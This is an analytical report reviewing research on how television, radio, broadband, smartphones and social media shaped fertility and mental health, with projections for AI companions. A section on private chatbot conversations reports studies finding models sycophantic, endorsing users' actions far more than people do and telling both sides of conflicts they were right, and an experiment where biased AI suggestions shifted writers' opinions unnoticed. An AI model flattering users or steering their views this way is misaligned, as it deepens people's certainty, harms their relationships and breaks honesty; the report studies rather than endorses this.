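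In June 2009 the American channel MTV launched *16 and Pregnant*, which followed teenagers through pregnancy and the exhausting months after it. Unlike the novelas, it made the life it showed, teenage parenthood, look worse than viewers might have imagined. The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine studied its effect on births in a 2015 paper. The show cut teen births by 4.3 percent, according to Kearney and Levine (2016).

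The show reached the whole country at once, so no area could serve as a comparison without it. The study instead compared local television markets by their earlier MTV ratings, from 2008 and 2009. Teenagers in markets with high ratings were more likely to come across the show. If it reduced teenage births, those births should have fallen further in these markets after June 2009. The method requires that, without the show, births would have followed parallel trends in markets with high and low MTV ratings.

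The economists David Jaeger, Theodore Joyce and Robert Kaestner argued that this assumption failed. From about 2007 to 2009, before the show existed, births to black teenagers were falling more slowly in markets with high MTV ratings than elsewhere, while births to Hispanic teenagers were falling faster in those markets. They suspected that the recession had affected these groups differently, and the estimated effect of the show shrank when they allowed for that.

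In *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, Kearney and Levine (2018) replied that trends among white teenagers had been parallel, and that white teenagers accounted for much of the effect. The critics could remove the effect in that group only by giving every market its own time trend. Kearney and Levine argued that, with six years of data, this leaves too little variation to detect an effect.

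That is a reasonable objection, but the placebo tests, which apply the method to false starting dates before the show, are harder to answer. Kearney and Levine reproduce 18 of these tests from an earlier draft by their critics, with curved trends for each market. The estimate for the true starting date is −1.59. Two of the false dates give larger falls (−1.79 and −1.91), and another gives a significant rise. Kearney and Levine point out that both larger falls come from windows beginning in 1999, long before the show. Even so, the method can't establish that the show had an effect, because it finds effects of this size before the show existed.

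The supposed mechanism is also in doubt. Kearney and Levine found more searches and tweets about birth control around the time of new episodes, and they note that many people tweeted that the show made them want to use it. In *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner found that the association was not significant, or was negative, once they included periods without new episodes. The show may have changed some viewers' minds, but we can't conclude from these data that it lowered the number of births.

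Researchers studying a new AI system could likewise compare places by how keen people already were on similar products, but they would face the same objection.

### When radio repeats the neighbours' views

A randomised experiment in rural Burkina Faso avoided the problem of diverging trends and found that a new medium can strengthen old norms (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, *Mass Media and Contraception Use*, 2026). The researchers worked in villages where television, newspapers and social media hardly existed. They gave solar-powered radios to randomly chosen women whose households had no radio. They also randomly chose 8 of 16 local stations to run a two-and-a-half-year family planning campaign, while the other 8 kept their usual programmes.

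| Comparison | Change in use of modern contraception |
|---|---|
| Offer of a radio, ordinary programmes | −4.6 points (−14%) |
| Offer of a radio, station running the campaign | +5.3 points (+16%) |
| Living in a campaign area, with or without a radio | +5.1 points (+17%) |

The fall with ordinary programmes surprised the researchers because the stations had no conservative agenda and all had agreed to run the campaign. Women who received radios didn't want more children than before and weren't more likely to believe that contraception causes sterility. But debates and phone-in shows filled 17 percent of peak listening time on these stations. Station managers reported that callers often condemned family planning, and presenters felt unprepared to contradict them. Women spoke during only 17 percent of peak time.

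Glennerster and colleagues suggest that the radio moved women towards what most people around them did. About two-thirds of women in the area weren't using modern contraception, so conforming meant not using it. The fall in use was largest, at 8.7 points, among the women with the most to lose from disapproval, who had wanted to avoid pregnancy but weren't using contraception when the study began.

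This explanation would also fit Brazil. Novelas brought in an outside norm from writers in big cities, some of them at odds with the military government, while a phone-in show broadcasts the norm its audience already holds. In the formula's terms, the family size that the medium showed was far below what the audience considered normal in Brazil, and close to it or above it in Burkina Faso.

The explanation is a conjecture, because the researchers didn't measure what women thought their neighbours believed. The fall itself is also uncertain. Its p-value is 0.042, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about one in 24 such experiments. A shift towards more traditional views of men and women disappeared when the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested.

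The evidence for the campaign is stronger. Comparing women with and without a new radio gave nearly the same result as comparing stations, and government records show that clinics in campaign areas gave 11 percent more contraceptive injections. The campaign corrected false beliefs. In campaign areas, 17 percent of women thought modern contraception causes sterility, compared with 26 percent elsewhere. Births were about 9 percent lower, although the campaign didn't change how many children women wanted. A medium can therefore change family size without altering any norm, by giving people facts that let them act on wishes they already have.

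### Eating in Fiji, playgrounds on St Helena

Broadcasts might also change how people see their own bodies. In 1995, television reached the Nadroga area of Fiji, where people had traditionally admired large bodies and eating disorders seemed rare. The psychiatrist Anne Becker and her colleagues gave a questionnaire to schoolgirls there within weeks, and to a different group three years later. They reported in 2002 that the share of girls whose scores suggested disordered eating had risen from 12.7 to 29.2 percent. The share who reported vomiting to control their weight had risen from zero to 11.3 percent.

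Each group had only about 65 girls, and the study had no comparison area without television. Becker notes that those years also brought rapid social and economic change. In later interviews with 30 schoolgirls, she explored how television had affected their identity and body image. This evidence makes an influence plausible, but it can't show how much of the increase television caused.

Friends' media exposure may matter as much as a girl's own. *Social network media exposure and adolescent eating pathology in Fiji* (Becker, 2011) found that girls whose friends had more media exposure had 1.6 times the odds of a high score for eating problems, whatever their own exposure. Girls choose friends who resemble them, which could produce the same pattern. But if the link is causal, a girl who never watches television can still absorb the new ideal from friends who do.

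Television reached St Helena, a remote British island in the South Atlantic, in the same year as Fiji. The psychologist Tony Charlton and his colleagues filmed children in school playgrounds before it arrived and again in later years. The children didn't become more aggressive or less kind to each other. By contrast, aggression rose in the Canadian town of Notel after television arrived.

Like the Fijian study, this one had no comparison group, so some other improvement could have hidden an effect of television. Charlton's team thought the community protected the children. Adults on a small island know each other's children and notice when one misbehaves, so violent programmes may have given the children ideas without changing what the people around them would tolerate. That explanation fits the shared-audience mechanism, but the researchers proposed it only after seeing the result.

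### Private conversations with the same few models

AI companions lack a broadcast's shared audience. A user may hear every evening that it's fine to live alone or stop speaking to her brother, but she doesn't know what her neighbours hear from their chatbots, so she learns nothing about what they would accept. If Arias's result holds more widely, a private conversation should change visible behaviour less than a broadcast with the same content, especially where relatives disapprove. Screenshots that users share can create an audience, but only for the few conversations that spread.

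A companion's answers also depend on who is asking. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning they tell users what they want to hear. In a 2025 study of 11 models, Myra Cheng and colleagues found the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In another 2025 study, Cheng's team described moral conflicts to models from each side in turn. In 48 percent of cases, the models told both parties they weren't in the wrong.

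A broadcaster can't tailor a novela to each viewer, so a woman who thinks eight children is normal sees the same family as a woman who thinks four is. A sycophantic chatbot repeats each woman's own view back to her. "What the medium shows" then equals her old idea, so the formula predicts that neither woman's view will change and the gap between them will stay at four children.

Sycophancy may widen such gaps. In the endorsement experiments, with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a reason to keep it agreeable. The experiments measured people's intentions after a short exchange, not whether they later reconciled with the other person, and developers can make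 newer models less flattering than those of 2025.

There is also evidence that chatbots make people more alike. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, each of which tends to repeat certain phrases and answers. In work updated in 2025, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed recordings of hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcast episodes. They found that after ChatGPT's release, speakers more often used words that are unusually common in its output, such as "delve" and "meticulous". Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with ChatGPT's help, but the shift also appeared in conversational podcasts.

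The evidence about writing is firmer. In a 2025 experiment, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, some with suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. In another experiment, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about social issues with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The writers' own views shifted towards that side, and most didn't notice the bias. But the researchers had built in the bias, as in experiments where chatbots argue for a political candidate, so the result shows that a model can shift opinions, not that ordinary models usually do.

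These findings are compatible if the model's effect depends on whether the user already has a view. A user who describes a quarrel has already taken a side, and the model tends to support it. Someone who asks for a better sentence has no such view, so they accept the model's default wording. AI companions should therefore make people more alike in their phrasing and in their opinions on matters they haven't thought about, and more sure of the views they already hold.

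People's views on family size are mostly settled, so a companion will probably reinforce whichever way a couple already leans on having a third child. Companions should therefore have less effect on births through norms than novelas did, though they could still affect births in other ways, as smartphones may have done by changing how often young people meet.

Privacy could matter more for people whose wishes conflict with local norms. A woman in Burkina Faso who wants to avoid pregnancy could ask a chatbot about side effects without hearing callers condemn her. An accurate answer might have some of the radio campaign's effect, but a sycophantic one might reinforce her fear that contraception will make her sterile.

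## Smartphones, meeting in person and births

Globo's novelas seem to have lowered births in Brazil by showing viewers small families. The internet can affect births in other ways, by changing how people find partners, what they know about contraception, whether they can work from home and how often they meet. Some of these changes may raise births and others lower them, and researchers have found both increases and decreases.

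### More marriages, fewer teenage births

In a 2015 study, the economist Andriana Bellou compared parts of the United States where households took up broadband at different times. Marriage rates among people aged 21 to 30 rose more where broadband spread faster. She argues that this happened because the internet made it easier to search for a partner, and found some signs that meeting online was replacing introductions through family and friends.

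Melanie Guldi and Chris Herbst reported in 2017 that broadband also reduced teenage births. They compared American counties between 1999 and 2007 and estimated that broadband explained at least 7 percent of the national decline in the teenage birth rate over those years. Broadband made it easier for teenagers to look up contraception and to get to know a wider range of people, and birth records can't show which mattered more.

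Like the German studies of clubs and voting, a 2019 paper by Francesco Billari, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella used quirks of the old telephone network to estimate the effects of broadband in Germany. They found that broadband led to more births among highly educated women aged 25 and over. It also made women more likely to work from home or part-time. They found no significant effect on less educated women, who less often have jobs they can do from home.

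Mobile internet in Nigeria had the opposite effect on a younger group. In *How 3G Internet Coverage Transforms Fertility Decisions in Nigeria*, Gao, Mullally and colleagues combined coverage maps with survey data on 82,657 women. A one-standard-deviation rise in local 3G coverage lowered the chance of giving birth by 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points among those aged 12 to 20, a relative fall of 11.4 to 15.7 percent. Coverage had no effect on women over 25. Women with coverage moved in with a partner later, stayed in school slightly longer and more often left unpaid family work for a paid job, but they didn't use more contraception. Phone companies may have built networks where paid work was growing anyway, which could also explain the fall in births. But births in different areas weren't diverging before 3G arrived, and the result holds under two of the corrected methods for staggered arrivals.

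Work probably mattered in both countries. Paid jobs gave young Nigerian women a reason to wait, while flexible jobs made it easier for older German women to have a child. AI companions don't offer jobs, so neither result helps much in predicting their effects. The American studies are more relevant because they concern finding partners and getting information.

Making it easier to meet people doesn't always produce couples. In *Wide and Shallow*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026) cite a study of how the dating app Tinder spread through American colleges by way of fraternities and sororities. Students had more casual sex but formed no more long-term relationships. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also estimate that going from no 4G coverage to full coverage in early adulthood lowered the share of women who had ever married by 34 percentage points. An effect that large is hard to believe, and their method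 relies on rugged terrain in a way that also causes problems in their work on teenage births.

### Counties with and without the iPhone

Myers and Hooper used the iPhone's arrival to study how smartphones affected births. They compared 914 American counties that AT&T's network covered almost completely with 1,399 that it barely reached, leaving out the 794 in between. They followed births from 2003 to 2011 and counted 2008 as the first year in which the iPhone could have affected births.

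They reweighted the comparison counties in two ways. One gives more weight to counties that resembled the covered ones in urbanisation, racial make-up and voting, and the other to counties where births had moved in parallel with those in the covered counties before the iPhone. The table shows both sets of results next to a placebo test. The test compares counties that only Verizon covered with counties that neither company covered, in years when Verizon's customers had no iPhone and its first big Android launch was too recent to affect births.

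| Mother's age | Effect, matched on population | Effect, matched on earlier births | Verizon placebo, 2008–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% | +0.6% (not significant) |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% | −0.4% (not significant) |
| 25–29 | −1.0% (not significant) | −1.3% | −3% to −5% |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% | −3% to −5% |
| 35–39 | −1.4% (not significant) | −1.3% | −3% to −5% |
| 40–44 | −6.4% (not significant) | −2.5% | −3.5% (not significant) |

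Myers and Hooper then calculated how many births there would have been without the iPhone. The teenage birth rate fell from 41.5 per 1,000 in 2007 to 31.2 in 2011. Without the phone, they estimate, it would have fallen only to 33.4 or 34.4, so the phone accounts for 21 or 31 percent of the drop. Among all women aged 15 to 44, the rate fell by 6.2 births per 1,000, and they attribute 2.1 to 3.2 of that decline to the iPhone. This is the source of the widely reported claim that the iPhone explains 33 to 52 percent of the decline in American fertility, but the estimate covers only the four years to 2011.

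The share is higher for all women than for teenagers because it includes births that women over 30 would supposedly have had without the iPhone. Births at those ages rose slightly between 2007 and 2011, and Myers and Hooper estimate that they would otherwise have risen more. By a rough calculation, this group accounts for about three-tenths of the missing births they attribute to the phone. But for women aged 25 to 39, the Verizon placebo test shows an "effect" about as large as the iPhone's or larger, even though no iPhone was involved. Myers and Hooper say this is why they base their main claims on ages 15 to 24. The 33 to 52 percent estimate should be treated with the same caution.

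The Sprint placebo also has a problem among women aged 20 to 24. Their births in 2008 and 2009 were 3.1 percent lower in counties that Sprint covered, a statistically significant gap almost as big as the smaller iPhone estimate for that age group. The placebo results for teenagers do not have this problem on either network.

### Cities, the recession and 77 counties

In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, the demographer Jennifer Dowd (2026) argues that the comparison isn't a natural experiment, because AT&T built its network where it expected to make money. Median household income was $74,000 in the covered counties and $56,300 in the others, and the covered counties were also far more urban. The housing crash and the recession arrived within months of the iPhone. If they lowered births more in richer, more urban counties, that difference would look like an effect of the phone.

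Reweighting can't do much about this because few places were both urban and without AT&T. Matching on population leaves the equivalent of 77 comparison counties out of 1,399. That method also did badly when Myers and Hooper tried false launch dates before 2007. In five of the six age groups, at least one false date gave a larger effect than the real date did in its first year. Matching on earlier births passed this test at the younger ages, so they prefer it. Dowd replies that passing proves little because the false dates all come before the recession.

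Myers and Hooper answer the recession objection by adjusting for unemployment, poverty, income and house prices. Their strictest version compares counties only within the same state. The estimates for ages 15 to 24 stay negative and significant throughout. Connecticut Public's *Can smartphones help explain the drop in birth rates?* (2026) also reports that the results held after adjusting for population density and the local economy.

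In their own ProMarket account, they put more weight on the rival networks. They argue that Verizon's and Sprint's coverage had no effect on births while those companies had no smartphones, and that births in their areas began to fall once Android phones arrived. The evidence for this fall is uneven. In 2011, births at ages 15 to 24 were about 8 percent lower in Sprint's counties. In Verizon's counties, the fall among teenagers was smaller and not significant, and births to women in their early twenties did not fall.

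A more basic problem with using these networks to rule out the recession is that the tests leave out every county AT&T served, so they mostly compare rural places with each other. They are good evidence that mobile coverage alone didn't lower teenage births in the countryside, but they can't show whether the recession lowered births more in cities. To find out, Dowd proposes checking whether AT&T's coverage also predicts home foreclosures in those years. If it does, the recession probably explains part of the fall in births.

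### Could so few phones matter?

Early iPhones were rare and had few functions. Dowd notes that the first model had no app store, that Instagram launched in October 2010, and that Snapchat launched in July 2011, too late to affect any birth in the study.

Myers and Hooper reply that a phone affects more people than its owner. In May 2011, about 14 percent of women and 15 percent of men aged 20 to 24 in covered counties had an iPhone. If they paired up at random, the share of couples with at least one owner would be

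1 − (0.86 × 0.85) = 0.27

By 2011, births in that age group were 3.7 or 10.1 percent lower, depending on the method. Dividing by 0.27 gives a fall of 14 or 37 percent among couples with an iPhone. That is a large effect for a phone to have, but it isn't absurd, and the true figure would be lower if phones also changed the social lives of couples without one.

The same arithmetic does not work for the first two years. When Myers and Hooper ended their analysis at 2009, they still found about 6 percent fewer teenage births. Most of the births in those two years came from pregnancies that began in 2007 and 2008, and the economist Tyler Cowen puts iPhone ownership in 2008 at 1.6 percent of adults. Owners were concentrated in covered counties, but even there fewer than 4 percent of couples would have included one. If none of those couples had had a baby, births would have fallen by less than 4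 percent.

For the early years, it seems more likely that something other than phones was lowering births in those counties than that a few people's phones changed the lives of many teenagers who didn't own one, within months. The study gives fair evidence that births to young women fell faster where AT&T had coverage, but much weaker evidence that the iPhone was the main reason. A smaller effect that grew as phones spread would also fit the data.

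### Less sex or more contraception

As Myers and Hooper say, even a perfect estimate of the effect on births wouldn't show that young people had stopped meeting. Nationally, the time people aged 15 to 19 spent with friends fell from 141 minutes a day in 2003 to 43 in 2024, but Dowd notes that it was fairly flat in the years the iPhone study covers. Myers and Hooper also linked time diaries to AT&T's coverage and estimated that coverage cut teenagers' time with friends by 20.5 percent, but the estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

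Two national surveys show different trends in teenage sexual activity. In the government survey that Myers and Hooper use, 24 percent of women aged 15 to 19 had had sex in the past month in 2002, and 25 percent in the late 2010s. Contraceptive use at last sex rose from 84 to 94 percent. In a survey of high school students, the share who had ever had intercourse fell from 47.8 percent in 2007 to 38.4 percent in 2019. Myers and Hooper trust the high school survey less, partly because the share of schools taking part fell from 81 percent in 2011 to 40 percent in 2023.

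If this reading of the surveys is right, contraception explains more of the fall in teenage births than staying at home does. Among women in their late twenties, the share who had had sex in the past month fell from 75 to 61 percent, and use of contraception rose.

A chatbot could affect either of these. One that gives a 17-year-old accurate answers about contraception might prevent an unintended pregnancy without reducing the time she spends with friends. Much of the decline in American births has been in unintended births to young women, so a fall in births does not necessarily mean that people are lonelier.

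### When everyone's friends are on the phone

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo argue in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (2026) that phones lowered teenage births by changing where friends spend time together. American time diaries show that 15- to 19-year-olds spent 68 minutes a day socializing in person in 2003 and 38 in 2019. (The 141 minutes above is higher because it also counts other activities done with a friend present, except work and class.) Computer use for leisure rose from 22 to 96 minutes, and television fell from 152 to 72. Membership of sports teams hardly changed, which fits the fringe principle that people give up loosely organized activities first.

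Their international evidence helps test whether the recession caused the fall in teenage births. Teenage birth rates began falling much faster around 2008 in 19 high-income countries, including Australia, which had no recession. In England, the under-18 conception rate fell by 1.3 percent a year before 2007 and 8.9 percent a year afterwards, and free contraception was available on the National Health Service throughout. A recession can't easily explain all of this. Phones could, but so could social networks, online video or anything else that spread through rich countries at the same time.

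Their evidence from within the United States is less convincing. They use the ruggedness of a county's terrain as an instrument for its internet coverage, and estimate that 10 extra percentage points of 4G coverage made the fall in teenage births from 2003 to 2018 about 10 points larger. When they instead follow the same counties from year to year, 10 extra points of coverage lower births by only 0.07 percent over four years, and even that effect disappears once they let urban and rural counties follow different trends. The result for fixed broadband is more robust, but it amounts to a 4.6 percent fall over the whole rollout, in a period when teenage births fell by about 70 percent.

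Hudson and Moscoso Boedo correctly say that the two methods answer different questions, but a gap of more than a hundredfold between the estimates still suggests that ruggedness affects births other than through 4G. Rugged counties are poorer, and adjusting for income removes about 65 percent of the 4G estimate. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo leave income out because faster internet may raise incomes. Olken's design in Java isolated the effect of hills on the signal, whereas a county's ruggedness also reflects its roads, its jobs and who has moved away.

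### How a habit tips

For AI companions, the more useful part of their paper is a simple model of how one person's choice depends on everyone else's. A teenager with a free afternoon either meets people in person or spends it on her phone, and m is the share of her friends who are on their phones.

value of meeting in person = α(1 − m) + θ

value of the phone = β + δm − p

Here θ is how much she personally likes going out, and α is how much better going out is when others are there. The phone has a basic usefulness β and a price p, and δ is how much better it gets when her friends are on it. She chooses the phone when it is worth at least as much, which rearranges to

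θ ≤ β − p − α + (δ + α)m

Each friend who switches to the phone makes it more useful to her, through δ, and leaves her one fewer person to meet, through α. Both effects are network externalities that push her towards the phone.

Whether this leads to a sudden change depends on how similar people's tastes are. Let f be the share of people, per unit of θ, who are close to indifferent. If 1 percent of a group switches, the right-hand side rises by (δ + α)/100, and another f × (δ + α) percent follow. When that product is above 1, each round of switching is bigger than the last. The habit can therefore tip if

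(δ + α) × max f > 1

where max f is the value of f at the point where tastes are most bunched together.

As an example, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo set α = 1 and δ = 2 and spread tastes along a bell-shaped logistic curve with a scale of 0.30. The curve's peak is 1/(4 × 0.30) = 0.83, so the product is 3 × 0.83 = 2.5 and the habit can tip. As the price of phones falls steadily, the share of teenagers using them rises gradually to about 11 percent and then jumps to more than 99 percent.

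The jump is also hard to undo. A teenager who gives up her phone afterwards finds nobody outside, so she goes back to it. Even if prices returned to their old level, the group might not go back to its old habits.

Real teenagers' in-person time fell by 44 percent, but gradually over 16 years rather than in a jump like this. The timing also fits poorly with the iPhone as the cause. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo place the tipping point in 2006 and 2007, as the share of American teenagers with any mobile phone rose from 45 percent in late 2004 to 63 percent in late 2006. Nearly all of those phones were for calls and texts. If their account is right, teenagers' social lives had started to change before the iPhone went on sale.

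### A companion needs no friends online

The model needs only one change to describe AI companions. A companion is no more useful to someone when her friends have one too, so δ = 0. What follows is this report's own calculation, not one that Hudson and Moscoso Boedo make. A person now chooses the companion over going out if

θ ≤ β − p − α + αm

The condition for tipping becomes α × max f > 1. With their illustrative values of α = 1 and max f = 0.83, the product is 0.83, so no sudden tipping occurs.

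People still affect each other through α, because someone who stays in with a companion is one person fewer to meet. Suppose a better model leads 1 percent of a town's young people to stay in. At the steepest point of the curve, their absence persuades another 0.83 percent to stay in, whose absence persuades another 0.69 percent, and so on:

1 + 0.83 + 0.83² + … = 1/(1 − 0.83) ≈ 6

A small shift in taste or technology can therefore grow to up to about six times its original size. The multiplier is much smaller while few people choose AI companions.

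| Share already choosing a companion over going out | Final change for each 1 percent who switch at first |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 6.0% |

An early trial that gives AI companions to a few hundred people in a town where hardly anyone else has one might correctly find that users go out slightly less and that their friends barely notice. But the same direct effect could produce a far larger effect across the community if companions became common.

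The multiplier of six shouldn't go into any forecast, since α = 1 and the scale of 0.30 are values chosen for a diagram, not measurements. They are also close to the point at which companions could tip a group, as phones do in the original model. An α above 1.2 would be enough, as would a δ above 0.2, a tenth of the phone's. δ may not be exactly zero, because having an AI partner probably becomes less embarrassing as more people admit to it, and friends might enjoy comparing characters. If company mattered half as much, with α = 0.5, the largest multiplier would be only 1.7.

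Whatever the exact values, the change is reversible as long as the group can't tip. If companions became expensive or a company withdrew them, people would gradually start going out again, reversing the earlier decline step by step. This prediction is more hopeful than the one for phones, but it assumes that the clubs, cafés and dance floors are still open by then.

The model also assumes that people use a companion during time they would otherwise spend going out in the evening. When they use one after midnight, or instead of scrolling, m doesn't rise and the model's conclusions don't follow.

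### AI partners and dating

AI companions may replace some meeting in person, and they come closest to serving the same function in romance, because some are sold as a girlfriend or boyfriend. For a 2025 report from Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, Brian Willoughby and colleagues surveyed nearly 3,000 American adults and found that 19 percent had chatted with an AI meant to simulate a romantic partner. Among those aged 18 to 30, 31 percent of men and 23 percent of women had done so.

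Match's 2025 survey of about 5,000 single Americans found something similar. More of them had used AI to help with dating, for example to write a profile or a message (26 percent), than had used it as a romantic companion (16 percent). Match sells dating apps, so it has an interest in the subject.

In a 2025 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, 19 percent of high-school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. The share who had had one themselves could be much lower, because a single such student could lead all of her classmates to say yes.

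None of these surveys shows whether anyone dated less. Most group people who flirted with a chatbot once, out of curiosity, with people who talk to one every night. Willoughby's team found more depression among users of romantic AI, but people who are depressed or single may be more likely to try it. The 2026 follow-up of Character.AI users comes closer because it linked heavier use to less time with people, but it didn't separate dates from other socializing.

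Some evidence points the other way. In a 2024 study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, about 23 percent said the app had encouraged their relationships with people, and 8 percent said it had displaced them. The students had kept using the app and were judging its effect on themselves, so these figures aren't conclusive either.

Earlier media suggest two hypotheses about AI and couples. If AI mostly helps people write to each other and calms their nerves before a first date, it might raise the number of couples, as Bellou found for broadband. If it mostly provides the affection people would otherwise seek from a partner, it should lower the number, particularly among people in their late teens and early twenties who haven't yet formed a habit of dating. Counting only first meetings could be misleading, since the Tinder result shows that they can increase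 while lasting relationships don't.

Births would be a poor early test of either hypothesis, because they come at least nine months after any change in behaviour and usually years after a couple meets. Researchers could learn more quickly by asking single people, before and after they start using an AI companion, how many first dates they had in the past month and how many led to a third date. The researchers would need a comparison group that started later for reasons unrelated to their dating lives.

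## Mood and mental health after television, broadband and Facebook

When commercial television reached part of West Germany in the late 1980s, adults there watched more and became more satisfied with their lives, even though people who watch a lot of television tend to be less happy than people who watch little. When Facebook reached American colleges about fifteen years later, students' mental health got worse. AI companions share features with both, so a forecast of their effect on mood depends on why television and Facebook affected people differently.

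### Commercial television in West Germany

West Germany had only public television until the 1980s, when its highest court allowed commercial channels. Cable was slow to arrive, and the law banned building new transmitters for commercial television. The channels could reach homes with an ordinary aerial only by using spare frequencies on public transmitters, most of them weak. The strongest, at Wesel in the west of the country, went to RTLplus in 1988, an entertainment channel known for the action series *Knight Rider*.

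*Television, health, and happiness* (Chadi and Hoffmann, 2026) compared West Germans within reach of that signal with those elsewhere in the country, using an annual survey of the same adults. Between 1987 and 1989, weekly viewing rose by about 1.6 hours more within reach of the signal than elsewhere, from an average of around 20 hours. Time on housework fell by a similar amount. Life satisfaction rose by 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while satisfaction with health and visits to the doctor didn't change significantly. People in the survey who watched more television were less satisfied with their lives, but the rise in satisfaction where viewing increased suggests that unhappy people watch more, not that watching makes them unhappy.

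A gain of 0.29 points is surprisingly large for an extra quarter of an hour a day, given that losing a job lowers life satisfaction by roughly 0.5 to 1 point on the same scale. Chadi and Hoffmann divide the gain by the extra viewing and get 0.18 points for each additional weekly hour. This assumes that the new channel made people happier only by making them watch for longer. But it also gave them something new to watch during the 20 hours a week they already spent watching. If they enjoyed those hours more, the 0.18 figure overstates the effect of the extra time.

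The main estimate also depends on one transmitter, so any other good news in that part of the country in 1989 could have produced the same result. Several checks make this less likely. Life satisfaction in the area wasn't already rising relative to other areas between 1985 and 1988, and the gain was still there in 1992, although it was weak in 1991. Adding areas served by less powerful transmitters gave similar results. This is good evidence that more television didn't make these adults unhappy, but weaker evidence that it made them much happier. The evidence doesn't cover children, and Chadi and Hoffmann note that other studies have found that television harms children's health.

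This result is compatible with Olken's finding that television weakened Javanese village groups. Someone who skips a meeting to watch *Knight Rider* may enjoy her evening but make the meeting duller for those who attend. The German estimate measures the effect of access to the signal, so it includes any such losses among neighbours who could also receive it. If those losses occurred, the viewers' gains seem to have outweighed them, at least for a few years.

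### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, gradually expanded to other colleges, and opened to the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combines the opening dates for 775 colleges with 17 waves of a national survey of student health. It compares how students' answers changed at colleges that had just got Facebook with how they changed at colleges that did not have it yet.

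Access to Facebook worsened students' scores on an index of poor mental health by 0.085 SD. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this equals about 2 more students in every 100 with depression, on top of the 25 who already had it. The share who said that depression or anxiety had hurt their academic work rose by 3 percentage points, from 13 percent.

Mental health at Harvard and the other early colleges might have followed a different trend from the late ones even without Facebook, so the researchers also compared students at the same college in the same term. In early 2006, for example, a final-year student at Harvard had had access to Facebook for more than three full semesters and a first-year student for only one. Longer exposure was associated with worse mental health here too. The main result also holds under the corrected methods for staggered arrivals.

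Braghieri and colleagues think the main cause was that students compared their own lives with what they saw of other people's. If all students knew exactly where they stood, about half would find themselves above the middle, so comparison needn't make the average person feel worse. But people mostly show others their best moments. If a student and her 90 friends each go to one good party a month, and the friends all mention theirs online, she sees an average of three party posts a day.

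The harm was greater among students who had more reason to feel worse off than their classmates, such as those who lived off campus or had credit card debt. Students also came to believe that their classmates drank more, although reports of their own drinking changed much less. Their beliefs about drinking became no more accurate, and one became less accurate. Their beliefs about drug use didn't change, which is consistent with Facebook having changed their beliefs about drinking, because profiles at the time often mentioned alcohol but rarely drugs.

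This evidence is good but indirect. Students who live off campus are also easier for friends to leave out of their plans, so less time with friends could explain part of the pattern. Distraction seems a less likely cause, since the share of students who reported problems with the internet or computer games rose only slightly, and not significantly in statistical terms.

*thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that Facebook in those years had profiles and friend lists but no feed of posts or general photo sharing. Braghieri and colleagues argue that later features probably made comparison worse, because an algorithm now picks the most engaging posts and people can read them anywhere. That is plausible, but the rollout ended too early to test it.

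### Fast internet and teenagers

Broadband brings social networks into the home along with video, games and everything else online, so studies of its arrival can find harm without showing which part of the internet caused it.

Spain built one of the world's most extensive fibre-optic networks between 2007 and 2019, but some provinces got it much sooner than others, partly because Telefónica, the largest phone company, expanded its network faster where it had strong competitors. In *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health*, Arenas-Arroyo, Fernandez-Kranz and Nollenberger (2022) used the number of lines installed in a province as an instrument for the number in use, to measure the effect of fibre use on hospital diagnoses of mental health problems.

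Fernández Kranz, one of the three researchers, summarised the results again in *El acceso a la banda ancha y la creciente brecha de género* (2025), after a journal had published the study. In both versions, more fibre led to more diagnoses among teenage girls, with no significant change among boys or among people aged 20 to 24. However, the reported effect sizes are very different.

| Change for one SD more fibre use, ages 15–19 | 2025 summary | Working paper |
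|---|---|---|
| Mental health diagnoses, girls and boys | +2.94% | +24.5% |
| Mental health diagnoses, girls | +4.24% | +35.3% |
| Self-harm and suicide attempts, girls | +13.5% | +112.3% |
| Deaths from suicide or self-harm, girls | +8.52% | up to +71% |

The working paper's figures are 8.3 times as large as the newer ones in every row. A new analysis would be very unlikely to shrink four results by exactly the same factor, so the researchers probably kept their estimates and changed the amount of extra fibre that the percentages refer to. Fernández Kranz gives that amount as 0.067 lines per person, but the working paper's figures imply about the same amount. The newer percentages are preferable, though the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

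A separate survey of about 96,000 Spanish teenagers suggests how fibre might have done harm. Where fibre spread, girls more often said that the internet frequently cut into their sleep, homework and time with family and friends, and that they had trouble going offline. For boys, only the effect on homework was clear. Online bullying didn't increase. The survey measured how often the internet interfered with these activities, so it can't show how many hours of sleep or company the girls lost.

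Churchill and Johnson (2026), in *Broadband Internet Access and Adolescent Mental Health in the U.S.*, found a similar pattern in American surveys from 2009 to 2019. When broadband access in a state was one standard deviation higher, 9.3 to 16.5 percent more teenagers reported suicidal thoughts. From a baseline of 17 students in every 100, that would be about 2 or 3 more. The increase was clearest among girls.

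The likely causes differ between the two countries, however. In the United States, girls reported more cyberbullying and more dissatisfaction with their bodies, while boys became less likely to get enough sleep. In Spain, girls lost sleep, but neither sex reported more bullying. The surveys used different questions, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the disagreement is a reason to trust the finding of harm more than either explanation for it.

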